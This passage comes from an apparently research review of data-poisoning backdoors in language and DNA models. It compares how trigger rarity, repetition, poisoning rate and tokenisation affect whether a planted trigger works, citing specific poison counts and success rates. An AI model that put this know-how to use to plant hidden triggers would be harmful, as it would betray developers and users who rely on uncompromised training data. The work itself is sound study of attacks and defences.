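Zhang and Emami (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Memory Dial*, that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. They trained GPT-2 models with a loss function that rewards confident predictions. A parameter from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 controls the strength of this reward. They sorted training texts into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens and measured the loss on 16 tokens after a 32-token prompt.

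| Average token frequency | Loss with dial at 0 | Loss with dial at 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Low | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

The figures only partly support the conclusion. Texts with rare tokens have the highest loss, but their loss falls the most, and the middle group has the lowest loss.

Zhang and Emami's findings largely stop conflicting with those of Nguyen and colleagues once we separate how common a sequence's tokens are from how often the whole sequence is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues build all their sequences from the same two equally common tokens, so only the number of repetitions varies. Zhang and Emami's groups differ in how common their tokens are, and a text made of common tokens may still occur only once.

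The two experiments also measure different things. Zhang and Emami compare losses at the end of training, while Nguyen and colleagues count the presentations needed to reach a threshold. Nguyen's models also memorise frequent sequences earlier, so at any given point in training they do better on those sequences. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that is 100 times rarer needs 1/25 as many presentations but still takes about four times as long to memorise.

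Zhang and Emami's result may not reflect memorisation, because common tokens are easier to predict in any text, including text the model has never seen. To separate memorisation from this effect, they would have to compare each group with unseen text of the same token frequency.

The effect of rare tokens may also depend on how memorisation is measured. Prashanth and colleagues found that models were more likely to reproduce a little-repeated text exactly if it contained no rare tokens. But they cite a study of translation models by Dankers and colleagues, which linked rare tokens to more counterfactual memorisation. Both findings can be true because a rare token is hard to predict, which often prevents an exact match but also gives the model more to learn from the example. For a trigger, which the model has to recognise but not reproduce, the counterfactual result is probably the better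 guide.

### Recitation and recollection

When a model exactly reproduces a text from its training data, Prashanth and colleagues call this "recitation" if the data contains at least six copies of the text, and "recollection" if it contains fewer and the text doesn't follow a simple pattern, such as counting. Recollection made up 4.5% of the text memorised by the smallest Pythia model and 11.3% of the text memorised by the largest. Larger models therefore memorise a larger amount of rare text, both in total and as a share of everything they memorise.

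Prashanth and colleagues found that among texts with at least six copies, further copies made almost no difference to the probability of memorisation. In the results of Xu and colleagues, however, overlap kept rising up to 128 copies. But Prashanth and colleagues studied text as it occurs in a real corpus, where the most repeated texts are often licences and web page templates, and they required only 32 correct tokens to count a text as memorised. The dividing line at six copies in their data is not a general threshold.

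Counting exact copies can also understate how often a model has seen a text. Many of the recollected texts were legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had learned small differences between versions of a familiar text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 outputs in which a model called Comma, given no prompt, copied at least 50 tokens from its training data. Half of the longest copied passages occurred only once in full in that data, but the first 50 tokens of these longest passages occurred a median of 25 times.

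In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some texts need many copies and others don't. They took saved versions of Pythia models from different stages of training and simulated the next weight update. They measured how closely the update from a text matched the direction that lowers the loss on that text, where 1 is an exact match. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for texts the model never memorised.

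Updates from other training data tended to undo what the model had learned about recited texts, but had almost no effect on recollected ones on average. Recited texts would therefore need repetition to restore what was lost. Rare texts that the model failed to memorise also experienced little of this interference, so a lack of interference can't be enough for recollection.

Eichin and colleagues studied only 128 texts per model, and their simulation leaves out part of the optimiser's update. They also failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the texts that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

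### Repeated fragments

A text that occurs once may still contain phrases that occur many times. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on one million sequences from each of six sources, such as emails, books and computer code. They made only one pass through each dataset. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model could reproduce 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt but could not do so before fine-tuning.

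Researchers trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using measurements from the model before fine-tuning. One measurement was how much the loss on a sequence fell after a single training step on it. For the Pythia model, the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above one that was not memorised in 90% to 99.9% of random pairs, depending on the source.

To find out why some sequences are memorised, the researchers counted how often each run of eight tokens in a continuation occurred elsewhere. Sequences that overlapped more with the pretraining data generally started with a lower loss or were quicker to learn. Among sequences that were about equally easy to learn, the memorised ones overlapped far more with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median count was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. The emails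 showed this pattern only when the researchers counted runs of 32 tokens instead of eight.

This suggests counting how often parts of a trigger phrase occur together, as well as how often the whole phrase and its single tokens occur. However, the evidence is only a correlation, because Borkar and colleagues didn't add or remove repeated fragments to test the effect.

### From recall to a working trigger

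Even memorising the poisoned examples word for word wouldn't guarantee a working backdoor. In Khilar's experiments, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with the user's wrong suggestion, so the payload depends on the question. Recalling the poisoned examples would not be enough to produce the payload for a new question.

A lack of recall doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of their repeated passages with varied, unrelated book text. This is closer to how a trigger appears, since a trigger also follows different text in different inputs. After 128 copies, the 8B model's output overlapped with the unchanged part of the original no more than unrelated text would. But its perplexity on the true continuation was 3.6, compared with 82 after one copy, so it had still learned a great deal about the passages.

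Speicher and colleagues tested how much context it takes for a model to recall part of a memorised random string. Once their Pythia model had memorised a string well, it could recall the next letter from the short stretch before it, even when they replaced everything earlier, as long as the replacement had the same mix of letters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the earlier text altogether.

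Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared models' ability to recall information with their ability to use it in a new form. They fine-tuned models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text, then asked questions about the events. Training on structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, while training on varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts, improved them more. When invented documents made up half or all of the training data, instead of 5%, the models seemed only to memorise the wording. Many copies of one poisoned document might similarly teach a model to recite the document without teaching it to respond to the trigger elsewhere, although the study didn't test backdoors.

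## Is a rare word easier to turn into a trigger than a common one?

In most experiments, a rare word needs fewer poisoned examples than a common one to become a working trigger. But almost any word works with enough poisoned examples, so experiments that use many of them show little difference between rare and common words.

Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, which give each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The payload is one of these labels, called the target label. To plant the backdoor, researchers insert the trigger into some training texts and change the labels of those texts to the target label.

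### Experiments in which most triggers succeed

In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tried trigger words of different frequencies on three datasets: IMDb film reviews, Amazon film and television reviews, and SST-5, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. Their IMDb examples range from "movie" (83,501 occurrences) to "potion" (20 occurrences). For IMDb and Amazon they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. For SST-5 they used BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on general text. They put the trigger at the beginning, middle or end of each text.

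The attack success rate was close to 100% in most settings. Rarer words did better, but Chen and colleagues call the advantage slight.

The amount of poison probably explains why. The default setup added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the final training set was poisoned. Suppose every clean review contains a certain word, half of these reviews are positive, and the target label is "positive". After the poisoning, 75% of the reviews that contain the word are positive. For a word that no clean review contains, the figure is 100%. Even the most common word therefore becomes good evidence for the target label, and its fixed position helps the model tell a planted use from a natural one. With the simplest triggers on SST-5, a poisoning rate of 2% was enough for a 100% success rate, so comparing rare and common words at or below that rate would have been more informative.

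In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) inserted the sentence "He is a strong actor" into 5% of the IMDb training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. They then repeated the experiment, changing only the word "strong" to "powerful", "capable" or "vigorous". "Strong" occurs 1,681 times in the dataset.

The table gives the share of positive test reviews that each model labelled negative after the researchers added the trigger. Doc2Vec turns a whole text into one list of numbers, from which a simpler statistical method (here naive Bayes or logistic regression) predicts the label. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT.

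| Word | Occurrences in IMDb | Doc2Vec, naive Bayes | Doc2Vec, logistic regression | LSTM | BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "powerful" | 980 | 21% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| "capable" | 433 | 70% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| "vigorous" | 18 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the trigger was the common word "strong", the attack's success rate was low on the LSTM but again 100% on BERT and RoBERTa. Rarity therefore made a trigger much more effective on the older LSTM but made no difference on the two newer models.

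Nearly all the success rates that Yavuz and Gursoy report are multiples of 1/33, so they probably come from about 33 test reviews. The rise from 42% to 91% would then be a rise from 14 reviews to 30, which is too large to attribute to the small sample. But the LSTM's results are erratic. With "powerful" as the trigger word, its success rate on IMDb went from 0% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 100% at 3%. On a second set of film reviews, it stayed at 0% even at a poisoning rate of 15%.

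A poisoning rate of 5% was too high to reveal an effect of word frequency in BERT or RoBERTa. BERT had already reached 100% with "powerful" at a rate of 1%. RoBERTa rose from 0% at 1% to 100% at 3%, so comparing the four words between those rates might have shown whether frequency matters for RoBERTa too.

Treating the adjective as the trigger is also a problem, because the words "He is a" and "actor" were the same in all four versions and a model can learn to respond to those instead. The BERT model that had trained on "powerful" also labelled every test review negative when the sentence called the actor "robust", a word the researchers had never used as a trigger. The frequency of "powerful" can't matter much to a backdoor that works without it. The BERT models that had trained on "capable" and "vigorous" didn't respond to "robust". Yavuz and Gursoy found no clear relation between a word's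 frequency and how far the backdoor spread to other words.

The four adjectives differ in more than frequency. Reviewers probably use "powerful" mostly as praise, so its natural uses would tend to occur in positive reviews, while the target label in this experiment was negative. An equally common but neutral word might have been easier to turn into a trigger.

### How many poisoned reviews a word needs

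A better way to measure the effect is to find the smallest amount of poison that works for each word. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) did this in *BFClass*, using BERT on the IMDb reviews with "positive" as the target label. They estimated the lowest poisoning rate at which the trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time for words of different frequencies.

The trigger words were inserted at random positions, which makes a backdoor harder to learn. With "director" as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack's success rate was 99.56% when the word was always in the same position and 22.85% when its position varied randomly. Random positions almost doubled the poisoning rate the attack needed.

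Li and colleagues measured how common a word is by its relative document frequency ρ, the share of training reviews that contain it. The poisoning rate that a word needed rose almost in a straight line with ρ. They drew a line underneath their results as a lower bound:

minimum poisoning rate ≥ 0.092ρ + 0.15

Li and colleagues define both the poisoning rate and ρ as ratios, but their formula only makes sense if both are percentages. For a word with no natural uses, the formula gives a poisoning rate of 0.15. The bounds they list for the rare words "beginnings" and "charter" are both 65 reviews, which is 0.15% of the 42,500 reviews in their training set. If 0.15 were a ratio, a word with no natural uses would need 15% of the reviews, or 6,375. For "the" they list 3,679 reviews, or 8.7%. The formula gives that result when ρ is about 92, and 92% is a plausible share of reviews to contain "the".

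With percentages, the bound works out as follows for a training set of 42,500 reviews.

| Share of reviews that contain the word | Natural reviews with the word | Lowest poisoning rate | Poisoned reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | almost 0 | 0.15% | 64 |
| 1% | 425 | 0.24% | 103 |
| 5% | 2,125 | 0.61% | 259 |
| 10% | 4,250 | 1.07% | 455 |
| 50% | 21,250 | 4.75% | 2,019 |

A word that appears in a tenth of all reviews therefore needs about seven times as much poison as a word that nobody uses. This effect is much larger than the one in *BadNL*. Both experiments insert single words into reviews, but Li and colleagues looked at the point where the attack only just succeeds.

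The formula's line lies below the results, so a word may need more poisoned reviews than the formula suggests. For "director", the formula gives a minimum of 282 poisoned reviews, or a poisoning rate of 0.66%, which is consistent with the word's failure as a trigger at 0.5%. In later tests, Li and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1% for each of several words that occur in about 5% of reviews, and these triggers succeeded about 95% of the time.

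The numbers 0.092 and 0.15 apply to one model and one dataset, and the model read only 64 tokens of each review. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a CNN (an older, smaller network) and with XLNet, another transformer, they got different lines. Models with more parameters needed less poison and had smaller slopes. This fits the results of Yavuz and Gursoy, in which word frequency mattered most for the simplest models.

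We also can't tell from the line whether an unused word needs a fixed number of poisoned reviews (64) or a fixed share of the training data (0.15%), because the size of the training set never changed. Li and colleagues applied the same percentages to two datasets of about 8,000 reviews each, where the bound for an unused word is only about 12 examples. That was good enough for finding triggers that someone had already planted, but it doesn't show that 12 examples are enough to plant one.

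### Competition from natural uses

The slope of the line means that the attacker needs at least one more poisoned review for about every 11 clean reviews that contain the word. This is probably because half of the clean IMDb reviews are negative, so a common word appears in many clean reviews whose label contradicts the backdoor.

Surprisingly, one poisoned review can offset as many as 11 natural ones. The word that occurs in 10% of reviews appears in 4,250 natural reviews. If these are evenly split between the two labels, adding 455 poisoned reviews puts the word in 2,580 positive reviews and 2,125 negative ones. Only 55% of the reviews containing the word are then positive, which is far too few for the trigger to work reliably on a model that just checks whether the word is present. If BERT can reach a 90% success rate with anything like this amount of poison, it must be able to tell most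 planted uses from natural ones. This is plausible, because a word inserted at random usually doesn't fit the sentence around it.

All these experiments are weakened by comparing different words, which also differ in length, meaning and tone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, avoided this by keeping the trigger the same and changing how often it occurred naturally. They trained German-to-English translation models on about 197,000 sentence pairs. One trigger was the German word for "immigrant", and the payload was a translation that put a hostile adjective before the word. They removed all natural uses of the trigger from the training data, then added back 0, 16, 128 or 1,024 sentences with the correct translation.

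Sixteen correct sentences roughly doubled the amount of poison the attack needed to succeed 80% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that natural uses compete with poisoned ones, since nothing else about the trigger changed. The competition was also much stronger than in the IMDb experiment. On the line Li and colleagues fitted, 16 natural uses would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by only one or two. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues made each poisoned pair by changing only the translation in a real one. The German word was in its normal place in the sentence, so the model had no odd context to help it tell the poisoned examples apart.

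The number of poisoned uses matters as well as their ratio to natural uses. When Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of both, the attack succeeded more often with 128 of each than with 16 of each, and more often still with 1,024. A model seems to need a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the payload at all, regardless of how many natural uses there are.

Natural uses also interfere when the trigger is a grammatical pattern instead of a word. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing the tense of a sentence. On IMDb, where 44% of reviews already contain the present perfect, the success rate with that tense was about 10% lower than with a very rare one ("will have been enjoying"). On SST-5, where only 5.3% of texts contain the present perfect, the difference was 0.5%. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in computer code in *Semantically-Equivalent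 Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. The more common a coding style was in the clean data, the less well it worked as a trigger, and the average success rate was below 50% once the style reached 60% of the examples.

But Chen and colleagues may attribute too much to frequency. Their passive-voice trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on SST-5 and 94.1% on IMDb, and they explain the gap by the share of clean texts that contain the passive, 0.7% in SST-5 and 3.0% in IMDb. But a share of 5.3% lowered the success rate of their present-perfect trigger by only half a percent on SST-5, so 3.0% is unlikely to account for a gap of almost six points. They also used different models for the two datasets, an LSTM for IMDb and BERT for SST-5, which could explain much of the difference in both experiments.

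It isn't clear how well this carries over to large language models that generate text. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) planted a range of triggers in separate copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and measured how often the payload appeared with and without the trigger. The best triggers were long, formatted phrases of the kind that usually introduce a task. With these, the payload appeared on 94% to 95% of the inputs that contained the trigger and on 0% to 18% of the others. Short medical phrases did worse because the payload often appeared without them, even though they are rare in text that resembles the model's pretraining data. Some of the long phrases contained more common parts, such as "Answer Choices". A trigger's length therefore seemed to matter more than its rarity, at least for keeping the payload from appearing without the trigger.

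### Why more duplication can also strengthen a backdoor

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict all of this in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, where they argue that a backdoor gets stronger the more often its trigger occurs in the training data. They describe a backdoor as the model memorising an element that many training examples share, such as a word, phrase or sentence structure, rather than a whole text. They call the fraction of training examples that contain an element its duplication frequency.

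Their theorem concerns the model's error on new texts that contain the trigger, where an error means that the model fails to give the target label. Let R be the expected error on such texts, and let R̂ be the average error on the N training examples that contain the trigger. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent samples is likely to be from the true average. For any one model, it gives

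P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

Training chooses one model from a set of d possible models. The probability that R exceeds R̂ by ε or more for at least one of them is at most d times as large. If we call this larger probability δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

The error R is then smaller than R̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This upper bound falls as the number of examples N grows, because quadrupling N halves ε.

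The proof assumes only two labels, a finite set of possible models, and N examples sampled independently from all the texts that could contain the trigger. It also assumes that all N examples have the target label.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem gives a direction but not a useful number. The version of BERT that Yavuz and Gursoy used has 110 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, ln d is about 2.4 billion, and ε falls below 1 only when N exceeds 1.2 billion. Since an error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound doesn't narrow the possible error for any realistic number of examples. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is lower.

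The experiment that Wang and colleagues use to support the theorem is more informative. They trained BERT on 6,920 film review sentences and planted backdoors with 1, 5, 25, 125 or 625 poisoned examples, using either a single word or a whole sentence as the trigger. For both triggers, the success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and was still below 50% with 25. This is consistent with the bound from *BFClass*, which would be a minimum of about 10 examples for an unused word in a dataset of this size. However, the two results suggest that the percentages from IMDb are too low for a small dataset.

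This experiment varies the poison count, whereas the experiments on rare and common words fix the poison count or the poisoning rate and vary the background frequency. Duplication frequency combines poison count and background frequency, because it counts every example that contains the trigger, whatever its label. It equals the poisoning rate when the trigger never occurs in clean text, but when the trigger is a common word, most of the examples counted are natural ones.

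Suppose an attacker adds 455 poisoned reviews to the IMDb data for an unused word and another 455 for a word that occurs in 10% of the clean reviews. The unused word then occurs in 455 reviews, all with the target label, so R̂ is 0 for a model that has learned these labels perfectly. The common word occurs in 4,705 reviews, so its duplication frequency is about ten times as high. But 2,125 of those reviews are negative, so a model that labels all 4,705 correctly fails to give the target label on 45% of them, and R̂ is 0.45. The upper bound can't fall below 0.45, however many more reviews in the same proportions the training data contains.

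These results are compatible because repeating a trigger together with the payload strengthens the backdoor, while natural uses of the trigger with other labels weaken the backdoor. The theorem covers only the first case, because its proof assumes that every example with the trigger has the target label.

A common word's natural uses don't always make it harder to turn into a trigger, though. When Wang and colleagues searched a dataset of offensive language for triggers, they found the meaningless word "tq", which they had planted, and three swear words they hadn't planted. All three were common in the dataset and strongly associated with the label "offensive", so adding one of them to a text was usually enough to make the model choose that label. They had become triggers without any poisoned examples because their natural uses already came with that label.

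## Why can a rare phrase fail as a trigger?

A phrase that never occurs in clean data may still fail as a trigger if its last token is very common. Koilakos and colleagues give this explanation for the DNA trigger that never activated. But they based it on a single failure, and other models have learned triggers that end in common tokens.

### A failed trigger in a DNA model

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A DNA language model reads part of the chain and predicts what comes next, much as a text model does. Koilakos and colleagues trained DNA models from scratch on public genome data. They made each poisoned example by inserting a short trigger at a random point in a real DNA sequence and replacing the next 1,000 or so letters with a fixed payload.

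One of their models, GENERator, has 800 million parameters and a tokeniser that cuts DNA into blocks of six letters. Four letters can form 4,096 such blocks, so the model has 4,096 ordinary tokens. The researchers trained three poisoned versions, each with a different trigger:

- The TATA trigger has 12 letters and contains a TATA box, a pattern that helps cells find where to start reading a gene.
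- The CTCF trigger has 18 letters and comes from the sites where a protein called CTCF attaches to DNA.
- The nullomer trigger has 24 letters and occurs nowhere in the training corpus, which is what "nullomer" means.

The payload was a run of about 1,000 As for the TATA and CTCF triggers, and a repeating 24-letter sequence for the nullomer.

The corpus originally contained the exact TATA trigger 462 times and the exact CTCF trigger twice. Koilakos and colleagues removed these from the clean training data, so none of the three triggers appeared in it. They then added more poison during training until poisoned examples made up 2% of all the examples the model had seen, or about 27,000 out of 1.34 million.

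The CTCF and nullomer backdoors worked almost perfectly. The TATA backdoor never activated above the level of noise.

### Predicting from the last token

The tokeniser splits the TATA trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, into ACGCCT and ATATAT. The pair never occurs in the clean training data, but ATATAT is the third most common token and occurs about 31 million times. It usually comes before another ATATAT, because DNA contains long stretches of alternating A and T.

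ATATAT makes up about 0.14% of the 22 billion training tokens, compared with nearly 7% for "the" in the Brown Corpus. Koilakos and colleagues therefore overstate how common the token is when they compare choosing it as a trigger to choosing "the" in English. In the idealised Zipf vocabulary of 100,000 words, a word as common as ATATAT would rank about 59th.

To compare the triggers, Koilakos and colleagues calculated an exposure ratio for each one:

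ρ = N_adv/N_nat

N_adv is the number of poisoned examples, and N_nat is the number of natural occurrences of the trigger's last token. For the TATA trigger, ρ is 0.00087, so ATATAT appeared in the training data about 1,150 times in ordinary DNA for every time it appeared in a poisoned trigger.

Suppose a predictor sees only the last token, and its predictions match the proportions in the training data. The poisoned examples then give the payload this share of the probability:

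N_adv/(N_adv + N_nat)

For the TATA trigger, this share is 27,000 out of 31,027,000, or 0.087%. A predictor that uses both tokens avoids this problem, because the pair occurs 27,000 times with the payload and never without it. It can learn to predict more ATATAT after ATATAT unless the token before it was ACGCCT. Its probability for the payload after the pair would then be close to 100%.

The table compares the last-token calculation with the measured probability of the payload's first token immediately after the trigger. For the poisoned models, the measured values are medians over 50 test prompts.

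| | TATA | CTCF | Nullomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in trigger | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposure ratio | 0.00087 | 0.00446 | 0.00394 |
| Payload share from the last token alone | 0.087% | 0.44% | 0.39% |
| Payload probability, clean model | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Payload probability, poisoned model | 0.21% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

With the TATA trigger, the poisoned model behaved much like a last-token predictor. The clean model already gave the payload's first token, AAAAAA, a probability of 0.14%, since this token sometimes follows ATATAT in ordinary DNA. Adding the 0.087% from the poisoned examples gives about 0.23%, close to the measured 0.21%. The model seems to have learned how the poison changed the average continuation of ATATAT, but not the exception for the full trigger. (The numbers are small enough that the match could be partly luck.)

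Language models generally learn short patterns before long ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of more than 1,400 saved models with word counts from their training data. Early in training, the predictions mostly followed the frequencies of single words, later those of word pairs, and then those of sequences of up to five words. The order was the same in three types of network. The TATA model may therefore have learned the two-token pattern of ATATAT and the token after it, but not yet the three-token pattern that includes ACGCCT. More training or more poison might have changed the result.

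### Does the common last token explain the failure?

The last-token calculation predicts that all three triggers will fail, because the payload's share is below 0.5% for each. The CTCF and nullomer triggers worked, so those models must have used earlier tokens as well. Even if all 1.34 million training examples had contained the TATA trigger, the payload's share after ATATAT would have been only about 4%, still too low for the trigger to work through its last token alone. The exposure ratio can therefore explain the TATA trigger's failure only if a common last token makes the exception harder to learn.

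Errors in factual recall offer some evidence that a rare phrase might fail as a trigger. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associated "North Korea" so strongly with the politician that "singer" had too little effect on its answer. To study this effect, they trained models on invented sequences in which a common pattern and a rarer one shared some tokens. The common pattern was between 2 and 100 times as frequent. The rate at which the models gave the common answer in place of the rare one rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio. The models also made this mistake more often when the tokens that distinguished the rare pattern made up a smaller part of it.

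Both results fit the TATA trigger, which has a very common last token and only one other token to set it apart. But a logarithmic effect is gradual. The last token occurred naturally about 224 times per poisoned example for the CTCF trigger and 1,150 times for the TATA trigger. On a logarithmic scale, that is about the same as the difference between 2 and 10. It seems too small to turn almost complete success into complete failure, although both ratios lie outside the range that Zhang and colleagues tested.

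Koilakos and colleagues also greatly overstate the frequency gap, describing the last token of the CTCF trigger as three orders of magnitude rarer than ATATAT. If the two triggers had equal numbers of poisoned examples, the exposure ratios imply that the CTCF token was only about five times rarer, with some 6 million occurrences. They seem to have confused frequency with rank, since ATATAT is third in the frequency list and the CTCF token is around the thousandth. The average token occurs about 5.4 million times in the training data, so by this estimate the CTCF trigger and the nullomer each end in a token that is slightly more common than average.

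Koilakos and colleagues also tested which trigger tokens affect the model's predictions. They replaced one token at a time with others of similar frequency and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of token x after the original trigger, and Q(x) is its probability after the replacement. Replacing ATATAT gave an average divergence of 0.295, compared with 0.107 for ACGCCT. The researchers concluded that the earlier token had too little influence for the model to learn an exception from it.

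The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it was run only on the clean model, which hadn't been trained on the payload and so hadn't learned to associate ACGCCT with it. The test measures how much a token matters for predicting ordinary DNA, not whether a model can learn to use it as part of a trigger. The first token of the CTCF trigger had about as little influence in the clean model, with a divergence of 0.113, yet that trigger worked.

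A test with misspelled triggers is more informative because it used the poisoned models. Changing one letter turns a six-letter token into a different token, but the nullomer backdoor fired on 86% of the misspelled prompts. Koilakos and colleagues changed each of the nullomer's four tokens equally often, so the last token was intact in only 75% of these prompts. The backdoor must therefore have fired on at least 44% of the prompts with a changed last token. This model had clearly learned to recognise the nullomer from several tokens together.

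The choice of payload can't explain the TATA failure either. Koilakos and colleagues point out that AAAAAA is only the 36th most common token after ATATAT. But the CTCF trigger had the same payload, and the clean model gave AAAAAA an even lower probability after that trigger.

The number of tokens is harder to rule out, because the TATA trigger had the fewest. Each trigger also had only one training run, so chance could have played a part. A more direct test would pair ACGCCT with last tokens of different frequencies, or put ATATAT first and ACGCCT last.

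### A second model with single-letter tokens

Koilakos and colleagues also planted three triggers in a second model, a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters, whose tokeniser treats every letter as a separate token. The TATA and CTCF triggers differed only slightly in length from those in GENERator, but the nullomer was an unrelated sequence of 20 letters. For each trigger, including TATA, the model wrote the payload in all 50 tests where the prompt ended in that trigger.

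Every token in this model is extremely common. If each letter makes up about a quarter of the 23.6 billion training tokens, it occurs roughly 5.9 billion times. Poisoning 1% of the training examples produced 28,800 poisoned examples, so the exposure ratio for the last letter is about 0.000005, nearly 180 times lower than the ratio for the failed trigger in GENERator. A common last token is therefore not enough to make a trigger fail.

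The same motif may have failed with one tokeniser and worked with the other because a single letter gives very little information about what comes next. A model with single-letter tokens has to combine many of them to predict anything well, whereas a model that reads ATATAT as one token can often predict the next token from that one alone. But the two models also differ in size, network design, training data and the timing of the poisoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

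Koilakos and colleagues also used single-letter tokens when they fine-tuned a published Evo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The CTCF trigger was in 1,720 of 50,000 training examples. The backdoor fired on 76% of attempts and never fired on DNA without the motif.

Even with a single tokeniser, the frequency of a string's component tokens can vary because the string can be split in different places. If ACGCCTATATAT starts one letter later in a block, GENERator's tokeniser puts ACGCC at the end of one token, makes TATATA the next token and puts the final T at the start of a third. The model then receives three different tokens in place of ACGCCT and ATATAT. Koilakos and colleagues prevented this by always inserting triggers at the start of a block. An attacker who published ordinary DNA sequences might not be able to control where the trigger falls within a block.

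The speed of learning is also evidence against a simple rule that rarer triggers are better. For each backdoor, the table shows what share of the examples seen were poisoned by the time it first worked on about 80% of prompts.

| Trigger | Six-letter tokens | Single-letter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.55% | 0.6% |
| Nullomer | 0.80% | 0.69% |

The nullomer needed more poisoned data than the CTCF motif in both models, although it was the only trigger that never occurred naturally. Its payload may be the reason, since a repeating sequence of 20 or 24 letters is harder to learn than a run of As. The models may also have already learned to recognise the CTCF motif from near-copies in ordinary DNA. The experiment changed the trigger and the payload together, so it can't separate these explanations.

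These thresholds all come from a schedule that put most of the poison late in training, which probably helped the backdoors. The same total amount of poison might not be enough if it came earlier.

### How a language model combines trigger tokens

Text models can learn a phrase of several tokens even when it appears in only a tiny fraction of their training data. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. One trigger, made up of three Latin words, makes a model switch from English to French. The models saw 25,600 poisoned examples of it, each only once, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text. The trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model.

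The number of poisoned examples is close to the 27,000 in GENERator, but the training data is at least about 100 times as large. A token that makes up 0.002% of two trillion tokens occurs 40 million times, more often than ATATAT occurs in the DNA data. Godey and colleagues don't report how common the trigger's tokens are, so its exposure ratio is unknown and could easily be lower than that of the failed DNA trigger.

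Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how the 8-billion-parameter model recognises this trigger, which its tokeniser splits into nine tokens. They ran the model on a text with the trigger and saved its internal values. Then they ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, restored the saved values one place at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

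Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 move information from the nine tokens to the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. Disrupting that position in any layer removes the backdoor.

A language model predicts the next token from its activations at the last position in the text. After a few layers, those activations contain information about earlier tokens as well as the last one. A trigger that ends in a common token can therefore still give the model a distinctive signal, provided the model has learned to combine the trigger's tokens.

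Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the trigger's words. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. Three of the four successful orders end in a different word from the original, so this backdoor doesn't depend on one particular last token. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words did much more damage. The model preferred French after 12% of the scrambled triggers, compared with 98% of the intact ones.

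The researchers propose that the model first assembles each word from its pieces, which must be in the right order, and then roughly adds the three words together. Models do something similar with ordinary text. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last piece of a split word usually comes to represent the whole word after three to five layers, but for 23% of words with several tokens, this representation never appeared. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of twelve models, describes two steps. Attention brings in information about the earlier pieces, and an MLP layer combines it with the last piece. That study used only common words that normally have a single token and split them artificially, so it doesn't show whether rare words work the same way.

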